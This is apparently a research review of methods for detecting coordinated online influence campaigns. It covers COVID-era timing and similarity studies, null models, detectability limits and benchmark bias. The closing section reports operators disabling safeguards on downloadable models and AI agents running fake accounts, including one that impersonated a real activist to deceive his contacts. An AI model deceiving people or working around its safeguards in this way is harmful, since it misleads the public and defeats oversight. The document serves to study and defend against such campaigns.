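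These percentages are also much higher than those from the Italian elections, where CooRnet flagged 1.3% of entities in 2018 and 7.4% in 2019. The vaccine researchers may have used a looser threshold or selected more active entities, but a label that applies to about half of a population is not much use for identifying suspects.

Few of the anti-vaccine links were confirmed as true. Roughly 74% to 80% were unverifiable using the fact-checkers' database, which leaves somewhere between 8% and 16% rated as problematic. The summary's phrase "problematic or unverifiable" is accurate, but most of the links it covers were unverifiable.

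### Accounts that retweeted within a second

Twitter data avoids one weakness of the Facebook studies, because each retweet is linked to the account that made it. In *Like a virus*, Graham, Bruns and colleagues (2020) examined 25.5 million retweets of 2.6 million tweets about the coronavirus, collected over ten days from late March 2020. They looked for pairs of accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same tweet within one second of each other.

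A single match within a second is weak evidence of coordination on a platform this busy. If a tweet receives 10,000 retweets spread evenly over a day, about 1,160 pairs of accounts will retweet it within a second of each other by chance. Repeated matches would be stronger evidence, but the network had 5,752 accounts and 6,559 co-retweets, so the average account took part in just over two, barely more than the minimum for repetition.

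The researchers regard these accounts as very likely to be bots or at least partly automated. Their close reading of ten clusters mostly supports this, and it is the best evidence for automation in any of the timing studies. Some Turkish accounts posted identical sequences of retweets at exactly the same times. But the ten clusters had very different purposes:

- Four seemed to be political, involving Turkey and Paraguay, Istanbul's mayor, the Saudi government, and opposition to Spain's government.
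- Two retweeted prize giveaways. One of these had spread a conspiracy theorist's tweet, probably because it contained the hashtag "#win".
- Two consisted of accounts that openly identified themselves as bots, including some belonging to a community of programmers.
- One promoted a marketing company, apparently through the accounts of its real employees.
- One retweeted medical content, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

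The employees' accounts appear to belong to real people who work for the company, but something else was controlling what they retweeted, so calling the accounts "fake" could be misleading. A reader looking at any one profile would probably think it was genuine.

The giveaway bots also show that the content of a coordinated message can mislead observers about the operator's intentions. Someone who saw only the conspiracy theorist's tweet and the accounts retweeting it within a second could have mistaken a group of accounts trying to win prizes for a disinformation campaign.

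In the second part of the study, Graham and colleagues looked for accounts promoting the theory that China had engineered the virus as a weapon. They also tried a limit of one minute, which they expected to capture some people as well as bots. This gave a network of 2,903 accounts. They read the 30 largest clusters and found that the accounts in 28 of them identified with Trump, QAnon or the Republican Party.

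This consistency could mean that someone was directing the accounts, but people who share a political identity also tend to retweet the same things. The researchers leave open whether committed members of these communities organised the activity or outsiders designed it to exploit them. They still call it "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which presupposes that the accounts were not just independent supporters who happened to be online at the same time.

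The report's estimate of the campaign's reach is weak. It says the bioweapon tweets made over five million "impressions", but nobody measured how many people saw them. The figure is the sum of 18,498 retweets and 31,783 likes, multiplied by 100 because of an advertising rule of thumb that about 1% of views lead to engagement. The median tweet received two retweets and three likes.

### Similar sources, with no time limit

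In *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, Yang, Pierri and colleagues (2020) searched for coordination without using timing. They compared more than 53 million tweets with more than 37 million Facebook posts from January to October 2020, looking for links to 674 websites with poor records for accuracy. They used TF-IDF and cosine similarity to measure how similar any two accounts were in their choices of these websites.

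On Twitter, the researchers kept accounts with at least ten tweets linking to these sites and connected pairs that scored above 0.99. On Facebook, the minimum for pages and groups was five posts, and the cut-off was 0.95. They chose these thresholds by inspecting the results, which is a sensible way to produce a manageable list of leads. But if they picked a cut-off because the clusters looked suspicious, their appearance can't then confirm that the method works.

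The Twitter data were a random tenth of all public tweets. An account would typically need about 100 relevant tweets for ten to appear in the sample, so this part of the study could include only very active accounts. It would have missed most of a large fleet whose members each posted 20 relevant links over the ten months.

Two accounts automatically score above 0.99 if they both link only to the same website. This may explain some of the Twitter clusters, which mostly shared the leading low-credibility sites, including The Gateway Pundit and the right-wing site Breitbart. The Facebook clusters shared a more varied list of sources, which is harder to explain by loyalty to one site.

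The researchers suggested that a single person or organisation might control some of the clusters. This was true of at least one group of Facebook pages, whose ownership anyone could have looked up. They belonged to *The Answer*, a brand of US radio stations owned by the publicly traded Salem Media Group. Other coordinated pages were affiliated with the Media Research Center, a non-profit, and some had millions of followers and a Facebook verification badge.

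The method correctly linked these pages, but an analyst who assumed that coordination must be covert would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the link. Yang, Pierri and colleagues instead concluded that COVID-19 misinformation was largely an "overt" phenomenon, in which prominent accounts openly promoted unreliable websites.

Their data on verified accounts strongly support this. On Twitter, verified accounts were 1.9% of the accounts that posted links to the unreliable sites, but they received almost 40% of the retweets. On Facebook, they were 4.5% of the accounts and received almost 70% of the reshares. The Gateway Pundit's official Facebook page, which would have remained even if every bot had been removed, accounted for 68% of all reshares of posts linking to its website.

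Twitter had more coordinated clusters than Facebook despite its stricter cut-off, but the researchers warn against concluding that Twitter had more abuse. Their Twitter data covered individual accounts, while their Facebook data covered popular pages and public groups.

### Did the coordinated accounts look automated?

Yang, Pierri and colleagues also looked for bots, but only on Twitter, because nobody had enough labelled data to build a similar tool for Facebook. They used BotometerLite, with a threshold of 0.5, to sort accounts into likely bots and likely humans. For each unreliable website, they then compared the number of tweets from humans (n_h) with the number from bots (n_b) and fitted the relationship

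n_h ∝ n_b^1.04

An exponent of 1 would mean that the two numbers rise in proportion, so a website with ten times as many bot tweets would also have ten times as many human tweets. With an exponent of 1.04, it has 10.96 times as many. The researchers describe this as weak bot amplification, about 4%.

The exponent is weak evidence even for this modest claim. It shows that websites popular with likely bots were also popular with likely humans, but not which group influenced the other or how many bots there were. For example, the exponent would have been 1 if bots had posted nine out of every ten tweets about every website.

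Mistakes by BotometerLite could also produce an exponent close to 1. If a classifier labelled a tenth of all accounts as bots at random, each website would get about nine "human" tweets for every "bot" tweet, and the two numbers would rise in proportion. The result is therefore compatible with bots having little influence, but also with the scores being poor at finding them.

An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer, 2020), compared the accounts more directly, using tweets from three weeks in March 2020. Likely bots made up 12.1% of the accounts that linked to unreliable sites, 11.7% of those that linked to any of the sites in the data, 10.6% of those that linked to the CDC and 6.5% of those that linked to the New York Times.

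The difference between 12.1% and 11.7% is far too small to show that bots preferred misinformation, given how often the scores are wrong. However, likely bots posted a significantly higher share of the tweets linking to unreliable sites than of other tweets. The researchers infer that a few hyperactive bots were amplifying these sites, but most of the tweets came from likely humans.

The researchers also built a network of 180 accounts that had shared similar sets of unreliable sites. Accounts with high bot scores did not dominate it. Several accounts posted suspiciously large amounts of partisan content, but a dedicated activist could just as easily do that. The method was rougher than in the later study, requiring only three links per account and a similarity above 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that popular websites may have distorted the results.

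*Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of near-simultaneous sharing and automation scores. It covers 1.24 million tweets about COVID-19 research papers. The researchers looked for accounts that retweeted the same posts within half-hour windows and classed the most central 1% as coordinated. Nearly all of these 306 accounts rejected the scientific consensus on subjects such as vaccines. Their stored Botometer scores did not differ significantly from those of random samples of other accounts.

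These results suggest that an automation score would have been little help in finding this network. They don't prove that the accounts were run by hand, because the researchers had bot scores only for accounts with at least ten relevant tweets, and Botometer may have missed some automation. Many of the accounts with the highest scores seemed to be openly automated. Almost 18% of the top 1% had names containing words such as "bot", "paper" or "preprint", and existed to share new research.

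This study provides better evidence than most of the others that the coordinated accounts behaved unusually. The person they promoted most, an anti-vaccine cardiologist, ranked only 82nd among the most retweeted opponents of the consensus in the whole dataset, so they were not simply retweeting whichever dissenting experts were popular. 59.2% of the coordinated accounts did nothing but retweet, compared with 30.6% of all accounts that had retweeted at least five times.

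A campaign to promote selected experts would produce this pattern, but so would a small circle of people who admire the same cardiologist and use Twitter mainly to share other people's posts. Efstratiou and colleagues say they cannot determine the intent behind the coordination.

### No record of who ran the accounts

To find out which explanation was right, the researchers would have needed ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who controlled each account and whether those people were working together. None of them had it for the full set of accounts they flagged. They used other evidence instead:

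| Study | Longest gap that counted as a match | How the researchers explained the accounts | Further evidence about the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | 1 second or 1 minute | Bots at 1 second; bots and people at 1 minute | Profiles, posts and bot scores |
| Ayers and colleagues | Under 10 seconds | A campaign that presumably used software | Content of posts about the trial |
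| Gruzd and colleagues | 71 seconds | Mobilised communities | Names, links and whether groups still existed |
| Efstratiou and colleagues | 30 minutes | Non-automated amplification with unknown intent | Bot scores and views on the science |
| Yang, Pierri and colleagues | None | Largely overt promotion, possibly with common owners | Page ownership and verification |

The time limits do not explain the disagreement. The mask study's 10-second limit is stricter than the press conference study's 71 seconds, so its accounts may well have included more bots. But both studies relied on CrowdTangle, and Gruzd and colleagues point out that it conceals who posts in a group. They therefore could not tell how many of the accounts had a single controller, and a 10-second limit would not have changed that.

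Account removals are a poor substitute for ground truth because they usually come without a stated reason. Yang, Pierri and colleagues noted that many of the accounts they found suspicious no longer existed. Twitter might have removed them for manipulation or for spreading false medical claims, or their owners might have left. Only removal for manipulation would confirm that the method had identified the accounts correctly.

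Nobody can therefore calculate the precision or recall of these studies for covert campaigns. The controllers that the researchers could identify most confidently were Salem Media Group and the marketing company, both of which were already publicly connected to the accounts.

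## Telling coordination from coincidence, and when a group is too small to find

Researchers who studied COVID-19 misinformation counted how often accounts coincided, but mostly did not calculate how often the same accounts would have coincided without coordinating. That calculation needs a *null model*, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. Mannocci and colleagues write in their survey that the field still lacks well-defined null models.

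Two papers from October 2026 propose ways to tell coordination from coincidence. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests whether accounts act unusually close together in time. It also calculates when a group is too small, or too loosely synchronised, for anyone to find it reliably. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) tests whether accounts choose unusually similar things to share, regardless of when they share them.

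### Why independent accounts act at the same time

News is the most obvious reason. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a program to distinguish ten state-backed Twitter campaigns from four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academics and a random set of accounts. The program used networks of accounts that retweeted each other, with no time limit, and of accounts that did the same thing within a minute. In the version that the researchers examined most closely, the retweet networks mattered most. They measured the program's accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

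F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector with low precision or low recall scores poorly. The program reached 0.98 on new activity from campaigns and communities it was trained on. Its best score on unfamiliar campaigns and communities was 0.71, mainly because it flagged more legitimate activity. That best score fell to 0.52 when only one example in ten came from a campaign.

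Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the program most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. On three of them, politicians were reacting to an event: Congress to the 2019 State of the Union address and to a declaration of national emergency, and Parliament to Remembrance Sunday. The researchers could not connect the other seven to any event.

Daily habits also produce coincidences. Suppose two strangers share the same link on the same day. If each does so at a random time, the chance that they share it within ten minutes of each other is 1.4%. If both use social media only between 8 and 9 in the evening, the chance is 31%.

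Very active accounts also coincide more often, even if we ignore when they post. Silva and colleagues shuffled hashtags among accounts in data on a Cuban campaign, preserving each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity. After shuffling, the median cosine similarity between two equally active accounts was about 0.2 if each had used ten hashtags, but above 0.9 if each had used 500.

Two pairs of accounts in the real data each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. A fixed cut-off, such as the 0.95 and 0.99 that Yang, Pierri and colleagues chose for their pandemic study, is therefore much easier for busy accounts to pass by chance than for quiet ones.

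### Four definitions of chance

Iannucci and colleagues keep the items each account acted on and randomise only the times, using four methods that preserve different amounts of the original timing.

| Null model | What it preserves | What can still look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | The period covered by all actions of that type | Daily habits and reactions to news |
| Uniform-account | The period in which each account was active | Daily habits and reactions to news |
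| Account-activity | The date of each action and the account's usual hours on that day of the week | Quick reactions to something new |
| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts acted on the item | Daily habits that two accounts share |

Suppose two fans of a politician share a video one minute after it appears. Their timing looks suspicious under the account-activity model, because each fan could have posted at any of their usual hours. But it looks ordinary under the item-virality model if hundreds of other people shared the video in the same few minutes.

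None of the four models adjusts for both an account's habits and an item's popularity. Iannucci and colleagues considered a joint model, but it would need further assumptions and might mistake real coordination for coincidence. The item-virality model already has this problem when a campaign makes a link popular, because the campaign's own posts count toward what the model treats as normal.

No null model can distinguish hidden coordination from the open kind, such as a radio company posting the same story to all its pages.

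### From time gaps to a score

To score a pair of accounts, Iannucci and colleagues take these steps:

1. For each item that both accounts acted on, measure the time from each action by one account to the other account's next action on that item. Average these gaps.
2. Randomise the times 100 times under the chosen null model. If r of the 100 random versions have an average gap at least as short as the real one, the p-value for that item is (r + 1)/101.
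3. Combine the p-values for all the items with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms and works out how unusual the total is.
4. Convert the combined p-value into a score, −ln(p) − 1.

This avoids having to choose a time window. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) point out in *Setting the clock* that researchers have not agreed on which one to use.

Suppose two accounts share three links, with p-values of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.022, and the pair scores 2.8. Two accounts that share only one link can't score more than 3.6, however close together they post, because the lowest possible p-value for one link is 1/101.

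Independent pairs score 0 on average if the null model is right. The *signal strength*, μ, is the average score of the pairs in a coordinated group. Iannucci and colleagues assume that a coordinating pair has a p-value below x with probability x^λ, where λ = 1/(1 + μ). At a signal strength of 0.85, about 20% of the group's pairs would have p-values below 0.05, compared with 5% of independent pairs.

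### How large a group must be

The scores for all pairs of n accounts can be arranged in a table with a row and a column for each account. If k of the accounts are coordinating, scores will tend to be higher in the block of cells where their rows and columns cross, but nobody knows which k accounts to look at. Mathematicians call finding this block the planted submatrix problem, and they had already studied when it is detectable. Iannucci and colleagues adapted their results to coordination.

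Detection is "impossible" when the signal is below

μ_IT = min{ √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)), √2 · n/k² }

Below this boundary, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real group is at least 0.34 for every possible test, however much computing power the analyst has. A test that ignored the data would have a total of 1.

Detection is "easy" when the signal is at or above

μ_comp = min{ √n / (k − 1), √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) }

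The term √n / (k − 1) comes from the spectral test, which looks for one strong pattern across the whole table. The other term comes from adding up all the scores. Between the two boundaries, detection is "hard", meaning there may be enough information to find the group, but neither of these quick tests can detect it.

For a population of 10,000 accounts, the formulas give these boundaries:

| Accounts in the group | Impossible below | Easy from | Group's pairs with p < 0.05 at the easy boundary |
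|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 23% |
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 5.9% |

Group size strongly affects detection because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A group of 20 accounts has 190 pairs, while a group of 500 has 124,750. The larger group may therefore be detectable even if each pair looks almost independent.

Checking every possible group of 20 accounts among 10,000 is impractical because there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ of them. In theory, this exhaustive search would find the group if the signal were above 1.14. For signals between 0.81 and 1.14, nobody has proved whether any test can find it.

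The boundaries are also approximations for large populations. Solving the underlying equation numerically lowers the "impossible" boundary for 20 accounts from 0.81 to about 0.73. For groups smaller than √n (100 accounts in this example), "hard" means only that the spectral and sum tests fail, and a better quick test might exist.

Signals just above the boundary are still hard to detect, even though they fall in the "easy" range. At a signal of 0.057, a group of 500 raises the sum of all the scores by only one standard deviation. Even with the best threshold, the chances of a false alarm and a miss would add up to about 62%. To keep each at 5%, the sum test would need a signal of about 0.19.

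The sum test can indicate that the scores are too high overall, but it doesn't identify any of the accounts. Finding a group's members is at least as hard as detecting that the group exists. The spectral test, which can help pick out the members, needs a signal of about 0.20 for a group of 500.

### What the calculation assumes

The formulas assume a single group of known size in which all pairs are equally synchronised. They also assume that every pair has a p-value and that each pair's score is independent of every other pair's. Real data break these assumptions. If account A always posts seconds after B, and B always posts seconds after C, then the score for A and C can't be independent of the other two pairs' scores. Many pairs of accounts have no items in common, so they have no p-value, and Iannucci and colleagues give them a score of 0. An operation may also have several teams that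 hardly overlap.

Dependence between pairs is probably the most serious problem. One popular video can produce thousands of synchronised pairs, as in the study of the hydroxychloroquine press conference. Under a null model that does not account for the video's popularity, these pairs look just like a coordinated group. The boundaries mark when a group can be distinguished from random noise, which is easier than distinguishing it from an excited audience.

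The sum test is also extremely sensitive to small errors in the null model. Under the account-activity model, the average link-sharing score for pairs of ordinary accounts was typically 0.005, when it should have been 0. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 accounts, so an error of 0.005 per pair would raise the total by 35 standard deviations, and the test would detect a group that did not exist.

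### The signal from shared links

Iannucci and colleagues measured the signal in the 26 influence operations that Cinus and colleagues used to validate their link method. The operations range in size from 5 to 3,658 accounts. The data, which include control accounts, come from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024).

The average signal from link sharing was 0.85 under the account-activity model. At that strength, among 10,000 accounts, a group of 20 would be barely above the "impossible" boundary, a group of 100 would fall in the hard range, and a group of 500 would be easy to detect. But the signal varied widely across individual operations, from 0.03 to 3.63.

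Under the item-virality model of chance, the average for the same accounts and posts was −0.072, so a typical operation would be undetectable at any size.

This result does not prove that the links were shared at the same time by coincidence. The data include only a sample of ordinary users, so many of the links have exactly two sharers. If each of the two accounts shared a link once, the item-virality model can only redraw their times from the two original ones. The redrawn gap can never be longer than the real gap, so the p-value is always 1, which gives a score of −1 if the accounts have no other links in common. When two campaign accounts post a link one second apart and no one else shares it, their timing therefore counts as evidence against coordination.

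The account-activity model has the opposite bias, because it makes independent reactions to a new link look coordinated. The true signal may lie between the two averages, but the data don't allow a more precise estimate.

### Finding the 26 operations

Iannucci and colleagues tested whether the theory predicts success in practice by trying to recover the operations' accounts. They divided the data into 199 "layers", each covering one operation and either one type of action or all types combined. They used a spectral method, which finds the strongest pattern in the table of scores and returns the accounts that contribute most to it.

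| Null model | Average link-sharing signal | Layers in the easy range | Median F1, easy | Median F1, hard | Median F1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 2.43 | 84% | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Uniform-account | 2.17 | 81% | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Account-activity | 0.85 | 54% | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Item-virality | −0.07 | 36% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The theory predicts failure well but success less reliably. Under every null model, the median F1 was close to zero in the hard and impossible layers. But under the account-activity model, the method also did no better than picking accounts at random in 31 of the 107 easy layers.

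Half the layers had no measurable signal under the item-virality model, yet their median F1 was 0.23, higher than in the hard layers. Evidently, some pairs can be strongly synchronised even when the average is at or below zero.

The scores in the table count only the campaign accounts that appear in each layer. In easy layers with one type of action, the median F1 was 0.39 to 0.48 and the median recall was 0.34 to 0.38 when measured against all of a campaign's accounts. The method typically missed more than 60% of a campaign's accounts even where detection should be easy in theory.

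Real investigators would probably do worse, because the researchers told the method how many campaign accounts to look for in each layer. The researchers also needed the campaign labels to measure the signal and decide which layers were easy. Nobody would have these counts or labels for an undiscovered campaign.

Iannucci and colleagues compare their results with 20 methods from an earlier study of the same operations, *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025). The best median F1 in that study was 0.39, for synchronised hashtags. The new method reached 0.62 for reposts under the uniform-account model, but it beat all 20 methods in only 10 of the 28 combinations of action type and null model. Across all action types, its best median was 0.40, which is hardly an improvement.

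The comparison is also imperfect because the two studies used the labels differently. The earlier study divided the accounts into clusters with each method, then used the labels to find and score the cluster that best matched the campaign. An investigator without labels would not know which cluster that was.

Silva and colleagues' test, which is based on what accounts share, had results that were just as uneven. They applied it to nine operations, using retweets, hashtags and links, and the best version had an average AUC of 0.75. It ranked the accounts in one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly. In one Iranian operation, six of the eight versions scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than campaign accounts.

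These figures cover only accounts that had shared at least ten different items, each used by at least ten accounts. In another Iranian operation, only 227 of the 2,519 campaign accounts met this requirement. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUC without scoring most of a campaign's accounts.

### Why combining types of action helped less than expected

Combining several types of action should make a group easier to find. If a group produces equally strong and independent signals in M types of action, adding the scores divides every boundary by √M, because the signal grows by a factor of M while the random variation grows only by √M. With the seven types in the study, the easy boundary for 100 accounts would fall from 1.01 to 0.38.

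The actual gain was smaller because the formula assumes that every pair has a score for all seven types of action, while the average pair had one for only 1.34 of them. A factor of 1/√1.34 would lower the boundaries by about 14%, compared with 62% if every pair had all seven scores.

Different parts of an operation also used different types of action. One team might repost the same messages while another promotes a hashtag. Adding the scores for different types of action dilutes the strongest signal with weaker ones. Under all four null models, an operation was easy to detect from the combined data only if it was already easy to detect from at least one type of action.

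Pooling all the p-values made the theory's predictions less dependent on the definition of chance. The four null models agreed on the range for 65% of operations after pooling, compared with 22% of layers with one type of action.

But pooling made the accounts harder to identify. Under the account-activity model, a method that searched for a group of the correct size had a median F1 of 0.12 on the pooled data, compared with 0.64 on the easy layers with one type of action. This is partly because the method had to find nearly the whole operation among more accounts in the pooled data.

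Keeping the types of action separate might work better. In the earlier study, a method that looked for groups across four separate layers ranked best on average for cluster precision, while counting only shared retweets ranked last of the 20 methods. Using several types protects an analyst against relying on a useless one.

### Why a dense cluster is not evidence of a campaign

Analysts often look for dense clusters, in which many accounts have strong ties to each other. Iannucci and colleagues tested this approach by repeatedly removing the account with the weakest connection to the rest and keeping the densest group found along the way. They then shuffled the scores among pairs of accounts 100 times and checked whether the real group was denser than those they found in the shuffled data.

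The group was significantly denser than expected under the account-activity model in 190 of the 199 layers, but it contained more campaign accounts than chance would explain in only 112. In the layers where detection is impossible in theory, 47 of 51 groups were significantly dense, but their median F1 was zero.

Shuffling treats all pairs as independent, so it removes the clusters that shared habits and interests create. A significant result shows that the scores are not randomly arranged, which is to be expected of human behaviour.

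Ordinary users were often more tightly synchronised than the accounts in the campaign. When applied to the pooled data, the spectral method returned accounts with stronger average ties than the campaign's own accounts under every null model, yet its median precision was only between 4% and 22%.

Some of these "ordinary" users may have been coordinating for other reasons. Seckin and colleagues warn that their control accounts could include spammers who work together to manipulate cryptocurrency prices. Finding such a group would count as a mistake in this test, even though the accounts were coordinating. If so, density is a better sign of coordination than the results suggest, but not a better way to find an influence operation.

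### When control accounts removed the evidence

Researchers can also compare suspicious accounts with real users instead of simulating chance. Such a comparison overturned a claim by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), whose *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among the Twitter campaigns of thirteen states.

Wang and colleagues counted retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts that Twitter had attributed to different states. They found about 36,000 in a collection of some 120 million tweets. They assumed that all these interactions were coordinated, so their count could not test whether any were. State-backed accounts that discuss the same international events would sometimes interact even without coordination.

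Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, compared the campaigns with control accounts from the data that Seckin and colleagues had collected. They looked at retweets and replies between campaigns, as well as shared retweets, links, hashtags, wording and very fast retweets. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

score = (S_c / S) · (S_c / P)

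Here S_c is how often the account retweeted or replied to the other state's campaign, S is its total number of retweets or replies, and P is the number of original posts by that campaign. For example, an account that directs 5 of its 100 retweets at a campaign with 1,000 posts scores 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025. The formula gives more weight to interactions between less active accounts and small campaigns, because busy accounts and large campaigns are more likely to interact by chance.

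They ran 197 tests of whether campaign accounts from two states had higher scores or stronger similarities than the corresponding controls. None was statistically significant. The combined campaign of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed closely connected to Qatar's, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Some of the contact between the campaigns may have been hostile, because the Egyptian and Emirati operation targeted Qatar.

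The result removes the evidence for collaboration but doesn't prove there was none. Six of the thirteen states in the original claim, including Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are missing from the control data. The test also compares whole groups of accounts, so a few collaborators among thousands might not change the result.

If campaigns and controls had behaved identically, about ten of the 197 tests would normally have been significant by chance, so it is a little surprising that none were. The researchers selected the controls through shared hashtags, which may have made them unusually similar to each other. Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that this method can make the comparison group too broad or too narrow.

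### The operations that hid poorly

The uniform null models, which are the simplest, recovered the 26 operations better than the more realistic models did. This is suspicious because uniform models ignore daily habits and breaking news, so they should confuse ordinary users with coordinated ones.

One possible reason is how the data were collected. Seckin and colleagues had the complete history of each campaign account, often covering several years, but for control accounts they collected at most 100 posts from the relevant dates. The uniform-account model spreads an account's actions over its active period, so the length of that period affects how surprising a coincidence looks.

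Suppose two accounts each share the same link once, an hour apart. If the data cover one day of each account's activity, the probability that the shares would fall that close together by chance is about 8%. If the data cover five years, it is about 1 in 22,000. The same behaviour looks far more suspicious in the campaign accounts only because the researchers had more of their history.

Iannucci and colleagues also suggest a more worrying explanation, which is that the benchmark may consist of operations that hid poorly. It includes only campaigns that Twitter caught. If Twitter found accounts partly because their behaviour was unusually synchronised, a detector of synchrony will do well on them. Campaigns that imitated ordinary timing better may never have entered the data.

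This selection bias affects every measurement of recall on these operations. A detector that finds 40% of the accounts in known campaigns might find a far smaller share in campaigns that Twitter missed, and the benchmark can't measure the difference. The operations ended by 2020, before language models could run social media accounts.

Iannucci and colleagues call for new benchmarks with more varied strategies, but outsiders can't easily build them because that would require platforms to identify campaign accounts and release their posts. Even the archive where Seckin and colleagues got the original campaign data is no longer public, according to their paper.

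## Influence campaigns run with AI agents, and how they were found

Most public knowledge of campaigns that use language models comes from journalists, social media platforms and the companies that provide the models. They often describe an operation's messages and suspected backers in detail, but say much less about how anyone first noticed it. Readers would need that information to judge whether timing methods or automation scores can find a fleet.

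### Agents that opened and ran accounts

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) is the most detailed reporting on agents running whole campaigns. It relied on security researchers and on US officials who spoke anonymously. The operators built their agents from Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. Hundreds of agents then filled fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok with false posts about politics.

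The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026. The article describes the Chinese campaign as state-backed too, but doesn't give its size or audience.

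Investigators traced the two Israeli campaigns to private companies. One was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official said IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts on all four platforms and replied to posts about Israel's national elections. Some of the content supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposed him.

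IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave the Times a different version, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 of them worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, with little success. Sellek said this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns.

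Whatever its purpose, Sellek's statement is the best confirmation that a large fleet existed, because it comes from the operator. The disagreement about where the accounts came from matters because the platforms might have noticed a burst of sign-ups if agents created thousands of accounts, or old accounts suddenly changing hands if IntelEye bought them.

It isn't clear from the reporting which clue first exposed any of these campaigns. Officials called them crude, so the accounts may have contained obvious mistakes, but nobody has said what they were. In an August report, Meta called the use of AI in such campaigns a "technically significant development" and identified Iranian and Israeli examples without giving details. No published evidence shows that near-simultaneous sharing or an automation score led investigators to the accounts.

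Campaigns like these may still be unusual. *More sophistication, less slop*, a study of the platform X by the US national-security contractor Two Six Technologies, found that inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company concludes that operators are not widely using agents to create accounts.

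This doesn't contradict the Times, which described Iranian and Israeli campaigns as well as a Chinese one, on several platforms. The study is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the company can count only the accounts it recognises as inauthentic. If agents passed as people well, its count could stay flat while the true number rose.

TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X announced in August 2026 that it had found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, some 18 times the highest number that Two Six Technologies counted for China. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, were posting about American data centres, claiming, for example, that the centres were raising household electricity bills, a concern that many real people share.

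X gave no details about who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the other 199,800 were doing. The two counts may differ because Two Six Technologies looked for active accounts, while a bot farm can contain many idle ones. X also did not say whether AI agents ran any of the accounts, so its announcement is poor evidence of a fleet of agents.

### Campaigns in which AI did other work

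Most of the other documented campaigns used AI to write posts, produce articles or handle paperwork. A campaign's use of AI does not show that agents ran its accounts, because a person may have asked a chatbot for each post and pasted it into X, in which case the person determined the timing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's language model. Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, had described a commercial service that used Claude to direct accounts. The nine later operations mostly used Claude for other tasks. The table lists the five of them that relied most heavily on fake social media accounts, with their ratings on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

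| Operator, according to Anthropic | Fake accounts | Main work done by Claude | Breakout rating | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 320 on X | Wrote articles for some 70 fake news sites | 2 | Continuing investigations in the region |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | About 1,000 on X | Built software for targeting Malaysian voters and managing the accounts | 2 | Internal detections |
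| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Number not given; Instagram, Telegram and X | Impersonated an activist and produced posts | 2 | Internal investigations |
| An actor linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 on several platforms | Wrote briefings, UN testimony and profiles of critics | 3 | Internal investigations |
| An unidentified person in Kenya | Number not given; mainly X | Wrote political posts in batches of 50 | 1 | A tip from OpenAI |

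The MEK-linked operation came closest to a fleet of agents. Its members shared one agent platform, where memory files held instructions, approved sources and banned words. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. It also read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. But people still had a lot of control, because a committee approved the content.

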